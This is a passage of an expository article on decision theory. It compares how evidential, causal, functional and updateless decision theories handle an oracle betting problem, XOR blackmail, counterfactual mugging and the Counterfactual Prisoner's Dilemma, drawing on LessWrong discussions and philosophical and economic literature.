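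| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | Gains $1 | Loses $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | Loses $1 | Gains $2 |

At these odds she should back the Yankees:

Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

Suppose Mary is an EDT agent. Just before she bets, an oracle who foresees both her choice and the result of the game tells her whether she will win her bet. If he says "you will win", she expects to gain $1 by backing the Yankees and $2 by backing the Red Sox. If he says "you will lose", she expects to lose $2 on the Yankees and $1 on the Red Sox. She therefore backs the Red Sox whatever he says. The Yankees still win nine games in ten, so she loses an average of 70 cents a game, when she could have gained 70 cents by ignoring him and backing the Yankees. Because she can foresee this, she would pay up to $1.40 beforehand to avoid hearing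 the announcement.

Arntzenius shows that similar reasoning can go wrong without an oracle. Let w be Mary's probability of winning her bet. If she uses the same w for both bets, backing the Yankees is worth w − 2(1 − w) = 3w − 2 dollars and backing the Red Sox is worth 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1. The Red Sox look $1 better for every value of w. But her probability of winning is 0.9 if she backs the Yankees and 0.1 if she backs the Red Sox. EDT normally avoids this mistake because it conditions on each act separately. Once the oracle has announced whether she wins, though, her probability of winning is the same for both bets, either 1 or 0, and nothing in EDT blocks the argument for the Red Sox.

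A CDT agent considers who will win the game, which her bet does not affect. In Arntzenius's calculation, she keeps her probability of 0.9 that the Yankees will win, bets on them whatever the oracle says, and gains 70 cents on average. He uses this result to answer one-boxers who defend EDT by pointing to the money its followers make in Newcomb's problem. *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012) replies that his example is subtly incoherent and that this undermines it as a case against EDT. In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes another case where EDT predictably does worse than CDT, but thinks that such comparisons don't show much. For almost any two theories, someone can invent a problem in which one of them does better on average.

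### Which announcements could be true

Whether the example is coherent depends partly on how Mary would respond to each announcement. She has four possible policies, and we can check what the oracle could truthfully say under each one.

| After "you will win" she backs | After "you will lose" she backs | True announcements if the Yankees win | True announcements if the Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|---|
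| Yankees | Yankees | Only "win" | Only "lose" |
| Red Sox | Red Sox | Only "lose" | Only "win" |
| Yankees | Red Sox | Either | Neither |
| Red Sox | Yankees | Neither | Either |

In the third row, Mary bets on the Yankees if the oracle says "you will win" and on the Red Sox if he says "you will lose". If the Yankees are going to win, either announcement would come true, because she would win after the first and lose after the second. If the Red Sox are going to win, her bets have the opposite results, so both announcements would be false and he cannot make either.

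In Arntzenius's example, the oracle makes a correct announcement before every game. Only the first two policies allow the announcement to be correct whichever team wins. The first gains 70 cents on average, and the second loses 70 cents. An agent who compares policies, as UDT and one version of FDT require, therefore backs the Yankees after either announcement.

If the oracle can stay silent, the problem statement has to say more. Suppose he speaks whenever he can do so truthfully, and Mary notices when he doesn't. Under the fourth policy, his silence tells her that the Yankees will win, so she backs them and gains $1. When the Red Sox are going to win, he can truthfully say either thing. She gains $2 if he says "win" and loses $2 if he says "lose". Let h be the probability that he says "win" when both would be true. Her average gain in dollars is:

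0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × [2h − 2(1 − h)] = 0.7 + 0.4h

This policy is at least as good as always backing the Yankees, and better unless the oracle always chooses the bad news. If he always chooses the good news, she averages $1.10, the most anyone could make by backing the winner every time. Yet after "you will win" she backs the Red Sox, as an EDT agent would. She is right to, because under this policy she hears those words only when the Red Sox are going to win.

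The third policy is much riskier. If Mary backs the Red Sox after silence, she averages 1.8h − 0.7 dollars, which is a gain of $1.10 with a friendly oracle and a loss of 70 cents with a hostile one. Neither oracle ever says anything false, so besides knowing that the oracle is always right, Mary needs to know how he chooses between two announcements that would both be true.

### Devices that defy predictions

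Under the fourth policy, Mary makes every announcement false whenever the Yankees win. A simple machine could do the same. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a "counterpredictive device", a box with a green light and a red light that receives a prediction of which light it will flash and then flashes the other one. The device doesn't need free will or randomness, since a short computer program could do this.

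A predictor who knows the laws of physics and the past, and can calculate as fast as he likes, still cannot correctly tell this box what it will do. His prediction is one of the causes of the flash, so he has to predict his own prediction first, and each answer he reaches makes him change it. He avoids this difficulty if he keeps the prediction to himself and the box gets its input from someone else. The predictor in the ordinary Newcomb problem doesn't tell the agent her prediction either, so she never has to find one that stays true after the agent hears it.

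Ismael also describes the opposite case, in which somebody asks an oracle how he will answer that very question. Any answer he gives will be true, so he can choose the one whose effects he likes best. The table's "either" entries give the oracle the same freedom, and a hostile oracle can use it to make Mary lose money.

Ismael argues that a deterministic universe need not allow a perfect oracle, even though the past and the laws fix the future. A predictor inside the universe would need to know the universe's total state, and no amount of local information can establish that nothing has been left out. She adds that people who hear a prediction can defy it if they want to. An author who puts an oracle in a decision problem therefore has to rule out such people or let the oracle withhold its predictions.

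### A bettor who can predict herself

Arntzenius notes that his calculation for CDT assumes the bettor has no opinion about which bet she will make. If Mary initially thinks each bet equally likely, whichever team is going to win, either announcement leaves her probability of a Yankees win at 0.9. But if she is sure that she will back the Yankees and hears "You will lose", she can infer that the Red Sox will win, so she should switch. Once she expects to switch, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win, so she should switch back.

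Let c be her probability, after hearing the announcement, that she will back the Yankees. If the oracle said "lose", the Yankees win only if she backs the Red Sox, so her probability that they win is 1 − c. If he said "win", it is c. CDT gives these values in dollars:

| Announcement | Backing the Yankees | Backing the Red Sox | CDT favours the Yankees if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will lose" | 1 − 3c | 3c − 1 | c is below 1/3 |
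| "You will win" | 3c − 2 | 2 − 3c | c is above 2/3 |

If the oracle announces "you will lose", CDT advises against whichever bet the agent is confident she will make, and if it announces "you will win", CDT supports that bet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to the example because the announcement makes her decision unstable. The LessWrong writer Chris Leong replies that the oracle might know how many times she will change her mind before she bets.

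Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, finds the same two patterns in problems without an oracle. In a case by Gibbard and Harper, a traveller must choose between Aleppo and Damascus, and Death is waiting in the city where he predicted she would go. As she becomes more confident that she will go to one city, CDT tells her to go to the other. If her fairy godmother has left a cake in the predicted city instead, CDT tells her to go wherever she already expects to go. Gallow considers both results a defect in CDT, but one that was already known, so he concludes that knowledge of the future creates no new problem for the theory.

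He also shows that the right choice depends on exactly what the oracle predicts. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 for heads, and the oracle says that the coin will land tails. The agent should refuse the bet, because the coin will land tails whether or not she bets, and she would lose $50 by betting.

In another problem, she must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If she flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. There is no bet on the white coin. The oracle says that the coin she flips will land tails. An EDT agent flips the white coin because, given the announcement, flipping the black one is certain to lose her $90. Gallow objects that if she flips the white coin, the announcement was about that coin and gave her no information about how the black one would have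 landed. Flipping the black coin would then have been worth 2/3 × $90 − 1/3 × $90 = $30. If b is her probability of flipping the black coin, CDT values flipping it at 30 − 120b dollars, so she should flip it if b is below 1/4.

Gallow warns against moving from "the coin will land tails" to "the coin will land tails no matter what I do". The agent who has to choose a coin knows only the first claim. Similarly, the announcement Mary hears is about whichever bet she makes, and she cannot simply assume it would also hold for the other.

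### Does the announcement cover the rejected bet?

Leong (2021), in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, argues that EDT goes wrong here. Suppose the oracle knows that the Yankees will win, and that Mary will bet on them if he tells her she will win her bet. He can then safely tell her that. If she would have bet on the Red Sox after hearing this, he would not have said it. According to Leong, a prediction has to hold only in the world that actually comes about.

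This removes the argument for the Red Sox, but it doesn't give Mary an argument for the Yankees. If she hears "you will win" and backs the Yankees, they win, and backing the Red Sox would have lost her $1. If she instead backs the Red Sox, they win, and backing the Yankees would have lost her $2. Whichever bet she makes looks right to her. To choose between them, she has to use the fact that the Yankees win nine games in ten, which she can do by comparing policies.

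Leong thinks the example also damages the case for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because that case holds the prediction constant whatever the agent does. He admits that he may have shown only that announced predictions can vary with the agent's choice. He also says that EDT and CDT both apply the oracle's prediction in every alternative, but this conflates two assumptions. An EDT agent assumes that the announcement would be true whichever bet she made, while a CDT agent assumes only that the oracle has made it, and allows that it would be false if she bet differently.

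In the comments, Vladimir Nesov proposed instead that a prediction has to hold only in the world where the oracle delivers it, which may not be the actual world. He imagined an oracle who charges an unavoidable fee of 100 units of utility for each prediction. The best strategy is then to make correct predictions impossible, so that the oracle never delivers one. If a unit is worth a dollar, Mary would lose an average of $99.30 a game by always backing the Yankees. Under the fourth policy, if she also bet on the Yankees whenever the oracle was silent, she would lose an average of between $8.90 and $9.30, because the oracle could speak only when the Red Sox were going to win.

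Leong preferred this wording because he thought it more general, but Nesov said that it left something out. In a game where Mary's policy keeps the oracle silent, we can still suppose that he says "you will win" and she responds as her policy requires, or that he says it and she does something else. The prediction needs to be true only in the first case, but "the world where he delivers it" could describe either. Another commenter pointed out that an oracle might work by simulating each possible announcement to see whether it comes true. Some of the simulated people would then hear false predictions from something that looked exactly like an oracle.

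Nesov went on to argue that an agent should assume the prediction is correct in every alternative she considers, even though nothing guarantees this. If she knew which alternatives it covered, she could make the oracle wrong by choosing one it didn't cover. If she doesn't know, she can't use the prediction without some such assumption. He compared this to her existing assumption that her decision procedure produces a different choice in each alternative, although it will produce only one. Similarly, if an oracle announced that the world would follow the laws of physics, we would want those laws to hold in the alternatives too, although a brain that followed them would not have made the other choice.

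Nesov's assumption makes the prediction usable, but it leads Mary to bet badly if she applies it after hearing the announcement. If "you will win" is true whichever bet she makes, she should back the Red Sox, and she again loses 70 cents a game. She can avoid this if she also lets the announcement itself vary with her policy. The assumption also fails when the oracle predicts the choice itself. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take $1 or $100, and the oracle tells her she will take the $1. That prediction can't be true in the alternative where she takes the $100. Gallow says she should take the $100 anyway, and conclude as she does so that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered what he said.

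Another critic thought Leong was solving a problem that did not exist. If a speaker says "you will win", and this causes Mary to back the Red Sox and lose, the critic argued, the speaker was never an oracle. A real oracle makes only true statements, so he will sometimes have to stay silent, and we don't need to limit his statements to a particular world. Leong had already accepted that some bettors would force an oracle into silence. The critic is right about what an oracle can say, as the table shows. But Mary has heard "you will win" and is comparing two bets, at most one of which fits what she heard, so she still needs to know what to assume about the other.

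Some predictions don't cause this difficulty. Nesov remarked that if an oracle says a taxi will arrive in one minute, you may as well grab your coat. The taxi will come either way. Another commenter replied that the oracles in thought experiments say something more like "You will grab your coat in time for the taxi." One reader suggested replacing the oracle with somebody who promises to fix the game so that Mary wins, whichever team she backs. She should then back the Red Sox and collect $2, so EDT's advice would be correct. The fixer and the oracle can both tell her "you will win your bet", but only the fixer would make this true of either bet.

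### What the wording settles

Many sentences in problem statements are ambiguous in this way. In an earlier post, *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, Leong compared pairs of sentences that might appear in a version of Newcomb's problem. "The first box always contains $1000" seems to cover every alternative, while "The first box contains $1000" might describe only what actually happens. Similarly, "Omega is a perfect predictor" suggests that the predictor, usually called Omega, would be right whatever the agent chose. But if an infallible source tells the agent that Omega will predict her choice correctly, this may be true only of the choice she is going to make.

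The argument for two-boxing needs the premise that box A "always" contains $1,000, or an equivalent. Suppose an agent is going to take only box B, and the two-boxer tells her that she is leaving $1,000 behind. If "box A contains $1,000" describes only what actually happens, it doesn't imply that she would have found $1,000 in box A if she had taken it. In practice, readers assume that she would have, because they know that money does not vanish from a box when someone reaches for it.

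Leong gives two other clues to whether a sentence describes only the actual case or also the alternatives. First, an author who begins with "the game works as follows" is probably stating rules that hold whatever the player does, since people normally try to win within a game's rules. Second, a sentence may seem unnecessary. An author might write that a box contains either nothing or $1 million, and then that in this case it contains $1 million. The first sentence would be pointless if it were only about the actual case, so a reader can take it to describe the alternatives. By itself, "The box in front of you contains $1 million" gives no such clue.

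He concludes that the alternatives an agent should consider are partly a matter of social convention. This raises a doubt about his erasure method from the last section, in which the agent forgets part of the problem until at least two options are consistent. The agent may not need to forget anything if the problem's wording already indicates which sentences hold in every alternative. If it doesn't, the problem statement is ambiguous, and someone has to decide how to read it.

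Leong recognises that this sounds odd, because the alternatives determine which decision is best, and surely that is not up to convention. He leaves the answer for a later post, hinting at it only with a comment in which Abram Demski places probabilities somewhere between subjective and objective.

One critic replied that counterfactuals exist only in the mind, so they depend on people's models and conventions. The critic argued that there is one world, that an agent inside it can only learn more about it, and that the paired sentences are therefore identical, though some sound more confused than others. The critic also saw no difference between the opaque and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem. Leong largely shared the intuition that there is only one world, but thought people could still build a meaningful, though not unique, notion of counterfactuals within their models. The critic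 doubted that this was useful, because people who wrote about it seemed to end up more confused.

The fixer and the oracle test this criticism well. A person who backs the Red Sox whenever the fixer promises "you will win" gains $2 each time, while a person who backs them whatever the oracle says loses an average of 70 cents a game. These are results over many actual games, so even someone who believes in only one world has to distinguish the two cases. Whether a sentence holds for either bet or only for the bet Mary makes can therefore affect how much money a bettor ends up with.

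The same test limits Leong's thesis. Convention helps a reader work out whether "you will win" comes from a fixer or an oracle when the author has not said. Once we know which it is, and how the oracle chooses what to say, no convention can make it profitable to back the Red Sox every time against a 90% favourite. His thesis is most convincing for puzzles that consist of only a few sentences. An author could remove much of the ambiguity by describing how the prediction comes about, for example with a short program that takes Mary's policy and the result of the game and returns an announcement.

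### A letter whose truth depends on the reply

An announcement can also link the agent's choice to something she cannot change. Gallow describes two Christmas presents, one for the agent and one for her sister, with a toy in one and a lump of coal in the other. The agent has a sticker to put on one present, and an oracle tells her that the one she puts it on contains the toy. An EDT agent who wants the toy puts the sticker on her own present, and would even pay to do so. CDT treats the sticker as worthless, because the toy is already in one of the boxes. Gallow quotes David Lewis's complaint that such agents are "managing the news".

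Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a more expensive version called XOR blackmail, after the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is always honest finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

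1. She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
2. She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

She receives the letter, which explains this rule, and has to decide whether to pay. Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, the sender does not threaten to do anything to her.

Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that the chance of termites was 1% before any letter came. An EDT agent conditions on having the letter, so she pays. If she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000.

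A CDT agent reasons that the termites are already there or they aren't. If p is her probability of having them, she expects to lose $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 × p by refusing, so she refuses whatever p is. If she knows that she is going to refuse, she can infer from the letter that she has termites, but she still has no reason to pay, because paying will not get rid of them.

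An FDT agent who ranks policies compares how she would do with and without termites.

| Policy | With termites (1%) | Without termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

She refuses too, and so does a UDT agent. Her policy determines when the predictor writes to her, but it has no effect on the termites. Whether people would pay or refuse, 1% of them have termites. Those who would pay get a letter 99% of the time, and those who would refuse get one 1% of the time, so the payers lose an extra $990 on average. Paying looks like protection only because the letters go to payers with sound houses and refusers with termites.

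The three theories disagree about which fact to give up. Suppose the homeowner is going to refuse, so she has both the letter and termites. She considers what would happen if she were someone who paid.

| Theory | Does she have the letter? | Does she have termites? | Has the sender followed his rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Yes | No | Yes |
| CDT | Yes | Yes | No |
| FDT | No | Yes | Yes |

An EDT agent holds fixed the letter's arrival and the predictor's rule, so she must imagine a house without termites. A CDT agent holds fixed the letter's arrival and the termites, so she must imagine that an honest predictor has broken his rule. An FDT agent holds fixed the rule and the termites, and concludes that the letter would not have come. The FDT agent's reading fits the letter's wording best, because the letter states a general rule for when the predictor sends it, and nothing in that rule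 allows her reply to affect the house.

An EDT agent's decision to pay does not depend on the predictor being perfect, though it might in the transparent box problem. She could have the letter whether she pays or refuses, so she never has to condition on something impossible. She would also pay if the predictor were right about her reply only 99% of the time. If she paid, her chance of termites would be about 0.01%, for an expected loss of about $1,102 including the payment. If she refused, her chance of termites would be 50%, for an expected loss of $500,000. To do better, she would have to decide how to respond before she saw the letter, when paying is still simply a $1,000 loss.

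## Counterfactual mugging: a payment that helps only if the coin had landed otherwise

The homeowner who decides in advance to ignore the predictor's letter does at least as well as if she had decided to pay, whether or not she has termites. In other problems, the policy that looks best beforehand costs the agent money in the situation she actually faces. The standard example is from Vladimir Nesov's 2009 LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a predictor whom the agent knows to be honest and accurate, tells her that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, he says, he would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid him the $100 after tails. Her answer now affects only whether she loses the $100.

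| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when Omega asks | Gains $10,000 | Loses $100 | Gains $4,950 |
| Refuse | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Before the toss, anyone who wants money should hope to be someone who would pay, because the expected gain is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, only the outcomes in the middle column are still possible, and paying loses $100 there.

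Nesov rules out several easy answers. The agent had no warning, so she could not have signed a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused. She will never meet Omega again. The coin is deterministic, and even if quantum physics implies that there are many worlds, it lands tails in nearly all of them, so she can't console herself that other versions of her are collecting the $10,000. A commenter pointed out that in 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case, devised by Josh Korff, in which a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. According to the LessWrong Wiki, Scott Garrabrant prefers the hidden-card game, in which Alice creates the same dilemma for herself and nobody seems to be tricking her.

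### What each theory recommends

A CDT agent considers what paying would cause. She would lose $100 and the coin would still have landed tails, so she refuses. If an EDT agent pays, she learns that she would have won $10,000 had the coin landed heads. But she has already conditioned on tails, which gives heads a probability of zero, so learning this doesn't raise her expected payoff and she refuses too. Either agent would commit to paying before the toss if she could. The LessWrong Wiki reports general agreement on this, and says the dispute is over what an agent should do if she has made no such commitment.

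A UDT agent still gives heads its pre-toss probability of one-half, so she compares an expected gain of $4,950 from paying with nothing from refusing, and pays. An FDT agent who ranks policies does the same.

The Wiki calls the answer of timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT, undefined. TDT's reason for taking one transparent box doesn't apply here, because the output of the agent's procedure affects whether the box is full but not how Omega's coin lands. If she treats the coin's result as fixed, paying costs her $100, even if she takes full account of the copy of her reasoning in Omega's prediction. She has a reason to pay only if she stops conditioning on tails. That change is enough by itself, so an updateless version of CDT would also pay, just as it would take one transparent box.

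The Wiki also distinguishes two kinds of problem in which updateless agents do well. In an all-upside case, the agent benefits in the same situation in which she makes the sacrifice. The hitchhiker at the cash machine, for example, is alive because she is someone who pays. Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case, where the benefit goes to a version of the agent who saw something else, so an agent who has just seen tails has gained nothing from her disposition to pay.

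### Reasons to pay, and the reply that heads did not happen

Someone who refuses to pay can accept every number in the table. She agrees that she would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, so she doesn't see why she should pay $100. Repeating the calculation won't persuade her, so a defender of paying needs another reason.

One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* suggested imagining that Omega says, "I would have given you $10,000, but I worked out that you would have refused to pay." Anyone who heard this would wish they were the sort of person who pays. Since both results are equally likely, they should want to be that sort of person now, which means paying when asked. Another commenter answered that the two results are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed. The first argument shows only what to wish for before the toss, which people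 who refuse to pay don't dispute.

She can also explain why Newcomb's problem was different. A person who never committed herself to one-boxing can still act as if she had, and she finds the million. In the mugging, a person who acts as if she had committed herself to paying loses $100 that she could have kept.

Paying seems more natural in a more lifelike example from the comments. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left, one of which must win. The agent is away, so her friend Bob buys one for her. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Several people thought she owed it to him, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that she has a friendship to protect and would like Bob to do the same again. Bob, unlike Omega, has also spent $100 on her behalf. These differences could easily explain why people feel she should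 pay.

A better argument appeals to consistency. An agent who considers future muggings before any coin has landed should want to pay in them. If she later hears "tails" and refuses, she has learned nothing new that would justify the change, because her plan already covered what to do after tails. A shopper who plans to go home if the store is closed does not change her mind when she finds it closed. If an agent endorses a plan for a case and then abandons it when the case arises, either her planning or her choosing seems flawed. An agent who could rewrite her own decision rule would choose one that prevents this.

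This is a strong reason to pay for people who have considered the problem in advance. Nesov's agent hasn't, which gives the refuser a reply. If the agent rewrites her decision rule after seeing tails, the rule that best serves her aims at that moment is one that pays in every future mugging but not in this one.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes closing the gap with a single general commitment. The reader resolves now to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This covers Omega's offer even if she never foresaw it. Demski and Garrabrant define UDT in nearly the same words, as doing what one's earlier self would have committed to do. The post, however, treats the idea as separate from decision theory. A payer can admit that handing over the $100 is irrational at that moment and still do it out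 of loyalty to her past self, just as people get up early because they told themselves to the night before. On this account, whether anyone could keep such a commitment when the stakes are high is a question for psychology.

Treating the payment as part of a general commitment makes paying easier to understand, without having to argue that the payer gains anything after tails. But this explanation applies only to someone who made the commitment before the coin landed. A person who first hears of the commitment from Omega after the toss still has the same reason to exclude this one payment.

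Another argument for paying, also used for the transparent boxes, is that the agent may herself be Omega's simulation, in which case the coin landed heads. If she gives this a probability of one half and wants the real agent to have money, paying has an expected value of $4,950 even by CDT's calculation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) asks whether, in general, a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about who and where she is would follow the policy that is best beforehand.

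The two numbers agree in the mugging, but they can differ. Suppose Omega asks for $101 after tails and would pay only $100 after heads. A policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. Now suppose he runs two simulations after heads, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to be either of them or the real person. If she expects the other simulation to pay, she calculates that paying is worth ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33. She would then accept a bad deal because of how Omega happens to make his predictions.

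Repeated play changes the problem more obviously. If Omega returned every week with a new coin, and paying now made him more likely to expect payment later, even a CDT agent could have reason to pay. The Wiki attributes a similar argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and reports his view that most people would pay if Omega were a familiar part of life and regularly made such offers. Someone who refuses a single offer can agree, because the later winnings would be real. People who imagine a familiar Omega may also be thinking of his next visit, which Nesov's statement of the problem excludes.

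Another kind of repetition makes paying look worse. Suppose Omega comes back every week but always refers to the same toss. Each time he asks for another $100 because it landed tails, and says he would have brought another $10,000 if it had landed heads. A UDT agent keeps paying for as long as he asks, because each payment is as good as the first by the probabilities she held before the toss. After 100 weeks she has lost $10,000, and no one has gained anything. She can say that she would have $1 million by now if the coin had landed heads. Her reasoning is the same as in the first week, but far fewer people would want to imitate her.

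### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Two LessWrong contributors, Chris Leong and Cousin_it, independently proposed a symmetric version of the mugging, which the LessWrong Wiki calls the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks her for $100 either way. He then gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

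| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An agent who considers only the side she has seen, and treats what she would have done on the other side as settled, saves $100 by refusing. But she refuses after either result, so she always gets nothing, while a consistent payer always gets $9,900 and doesn't have to weigh her own loss against somebody else's gain. This is a serious objection to one argument for refusing in the original mugging, that an agent should never consider a result she knows did not happen.

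But someone who refuses in the mugging can still pay in the symmetric game. She reasons the same way after heads as after tails, so if she pays after heads, she would very probably have paid after tails. People who pay therefore usually receive $10,000, just as people who one-box in Newcomb's problem usually find a full box. She can pay for her own actual benefit, without caring how she would have fared after tails. In the mugging, paying brings her no such benefit, so the symmetric game doesn't show that she should pay there.

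One reply makes the game asymmetric by having Omega ask for $100 after heads but $200 after tails. Someone who pays $100 might not pay $200, so her choice after one result no longer guarantees her choice after the other. She has to compare whole policies to see that always paying is worth $9,900 or $9,800, depending on the coin.

The change weakens the link between the two choices, but probably not enough. Suppose the agent has seen heads, and that supposing she pays raises her probability that she would have paid after tails by k. Paying is then worth:

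$10,000 × k − $100

This is positive whenever k is above 1%. After tails, where the price is $200, k has to be above 2%. Someone who thinks $100 is a good price for $10,000 will usually think the same of $200, so k is likely to be far above either threshold. She would lose her ordinary reason to pay only if the variant made the two choices almost unrelated.

If the players really were unrelated, the game would resemble a prisoner's dilemma between strangers, where many people think it is rational to defect, even though they wish both players would cooperate. The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a good argument against completely ignoring the outcome that didn't happen, but a weak argument for giving that outcome as much weight as a UDT agent does.

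### What economists say about closed branches

Economists have a similar dispute about decision trees, diagrams that branch at every choice and every chance event. In 1988 Peter Hammond argued for expected utility theory from the principle that a choice at any point in a tree should depend only on the consequences still possible from there. Refusing to pay Omega is consistent with this principle, because the branch in which paying would have helped is no longer possible after the coin toss.

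Huntley and Troffaes (2009), in *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making*, identify which decision rules obey a principle of this kind. In their example, a diner can take scones, or decline them and then choose between cake and ice cream. Once he has declined the scones, he can consult his plan for the whole meal, or ignore the scones and choose afresh. They call a rule factual if both methods always give the same answer, and counterfactual otherwise.

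A cautious rule that many people would find reasonable is counterfactual, because what it permits can depend on options that are no longer available. The rule rejects an option only if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. Suppose a person can stop with nothing, or go on to choose between losing $1 for certain and a gamble that either loses $2 or gains $2. If she applies the rule to the whole decision tree, she rejects the certain loss, because stopping would have been better in every case. Her plan therefore allows only the gamble if she goes on. But if she applies the rule only to the second choice, both options are acceptable, because neither is at least as good as the other in every case.

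Maximizing expected utility, by contrast, is factual. This seems to leave a puzzle, since an agent who maximizes expected utility before Omega's toss plans to pay, and the same agent refuses after tails. The explanation is that Huntley and Troffaes give each path through the tree a fixed payoff. In such a tree, if a fair coin comes first, the value of a plan is:

½ × (value of what she does after heads) + ½ × (value of what she does after tails)

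In an ordinary coin-flip problem, what an agent does after tails affects only the tails term of the expected utility sum, so the best plan always includes the act that is best after tails. Omega makes the payoff after heads depend on what she would do after tails. Paying instead of refusing therefore lowers the tails term by $50 and raises the heads term by $5,000. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of problem, so an agent can't defend refusal just by saying that expected utility theory ignores branches that can no longer occur.

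Some people think closed branches matter even in an ordinary tree. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either directly. The coin favours Abigail. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She replies that he has had his chance. If she followed Hammond's principle with these preferences, she would have to toss again after every result and would never give the treat to either child.

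The mother and the payer both carry out a plan after a coin toss has ruled out one outcome, but for different reasons. The mother does so because she cares about fairness and a fair toss has already happened. Her choice can fit standard theory if "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat" count as different outcomes. A payer might similarly say that, because she pays, she had a real chance of $10,000, which a refuser never had. That would explain why someone who valued having had the chance might hand over $100, but Nesov's problem is meant to be hard for someone who wants only the money.

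Edward McClennen defended a more general approach called resolute choice. A resolute person keeps to a plan she had good reason to adopt, even when she would otherwise prefer to abandon it, so someone who planned before the toss to pay would still pay after losing. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* objects that an agent can't keep to a plan for a situation she never anticipated. It raises the same objection to William MacAskill's "Global CDT", which uses causal reasoning to evaluate characters and rules as well as acts. Once the agent learns that a deterministic coin landed tails, heads was never possible, so Global CDT can't credit a character trait with what it would have won her on heads. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory avoids the difficulty by telling people to do what they would have bound themselves to do, even if they never thought about the situation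 beforehand.

### Caring about what did not happen

A payer could also say that she cares about the version of herself who would have seen heads. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) show in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that preferences about unrealised outcomes can be coherent. In their framework, the value of a decision can depend on what would have happened under the alternatives. For example, a doctor might regard a death that a new drug causes as worse than a death that it could have prevented.

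One example concerns a judge who can release people before trial or demand cash bail. Suppose 5/6 of them would avoid rearrest if released, 6/7 would avoid it under bail, and the two outcomes are independent. Out of every 42 people, bail would then prevent 6 rearrests and cause 5, so it is slightly better if the judge counts only rearrests. But if she gives a rearrest that bail prevents half the weight of one that it causes, she will compare 3 with 5 and release people. She needs to consider what would have happened to each person under the other decision, because the overall rearrest rates don't show this.

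Critics had argued that such preferences violate the standard axioms of expected utility. Koch and colleagues reply that the violations appear only if one describes a result solely by what actually happened. If the description also includes what would have happened under each alternative, the preferences can satisfy all the axioms. On this view, an ordinary decision-maker accepts one more axiom, that the outcomes of decisions she did not take are irrelevant.

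The result concerns the outcomes of decisions not taken, whereas Omega's offer depends on a coin toss, so it doesn't apply directly. But it does make the payer harder to dismiss as confused. Suppose that after tails she values each dollar she would have received after heads at w actual dollars. She should pay if $10,000 × w is more than $100, so any w above 0.01 is enough. Someone who refuses because their w is zero is just as coherent, so if paying depends on this preference, it is rational only for people who have it.

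*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a LessWrong post, doubts that people could have the preference by itself, because nobody cares about something they don't at some level believe is real. The post argues that defending FDT in situations the agent could not prepare for requires one of three claims about reality. The first is that other branches exist and the agent can help the people in them. The second is that the agent's choice can make the situation she sees impossible, so that something else happened instead. The third is that the agent is an abstract computation whose result determines what happens in the physical world.

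The second claim doesn't help in the mugging, since paying doesn't make tails impossible, but the other two might. Nesov's stipulation about the coin excludes a large population of quantum twins who saw heads, but it doesn't exclude the view that every possible world exists. If the agent is a computation that determines what she does after tails, the same computation determines what Omega would do after heads. Either view gives her something real to affect, which directly answers the refuser's reply. It also shifts the dispute to a question most people have no settled opinion about.

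In the comments, Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, says he stated such assumptions explicitly in his first post about it. The decision-maker in that post was a program that cared about what happened in other programs or mathematical structures. He thinks it was fair to criticize the presentation of FDT for leaving such assumptions implicit.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

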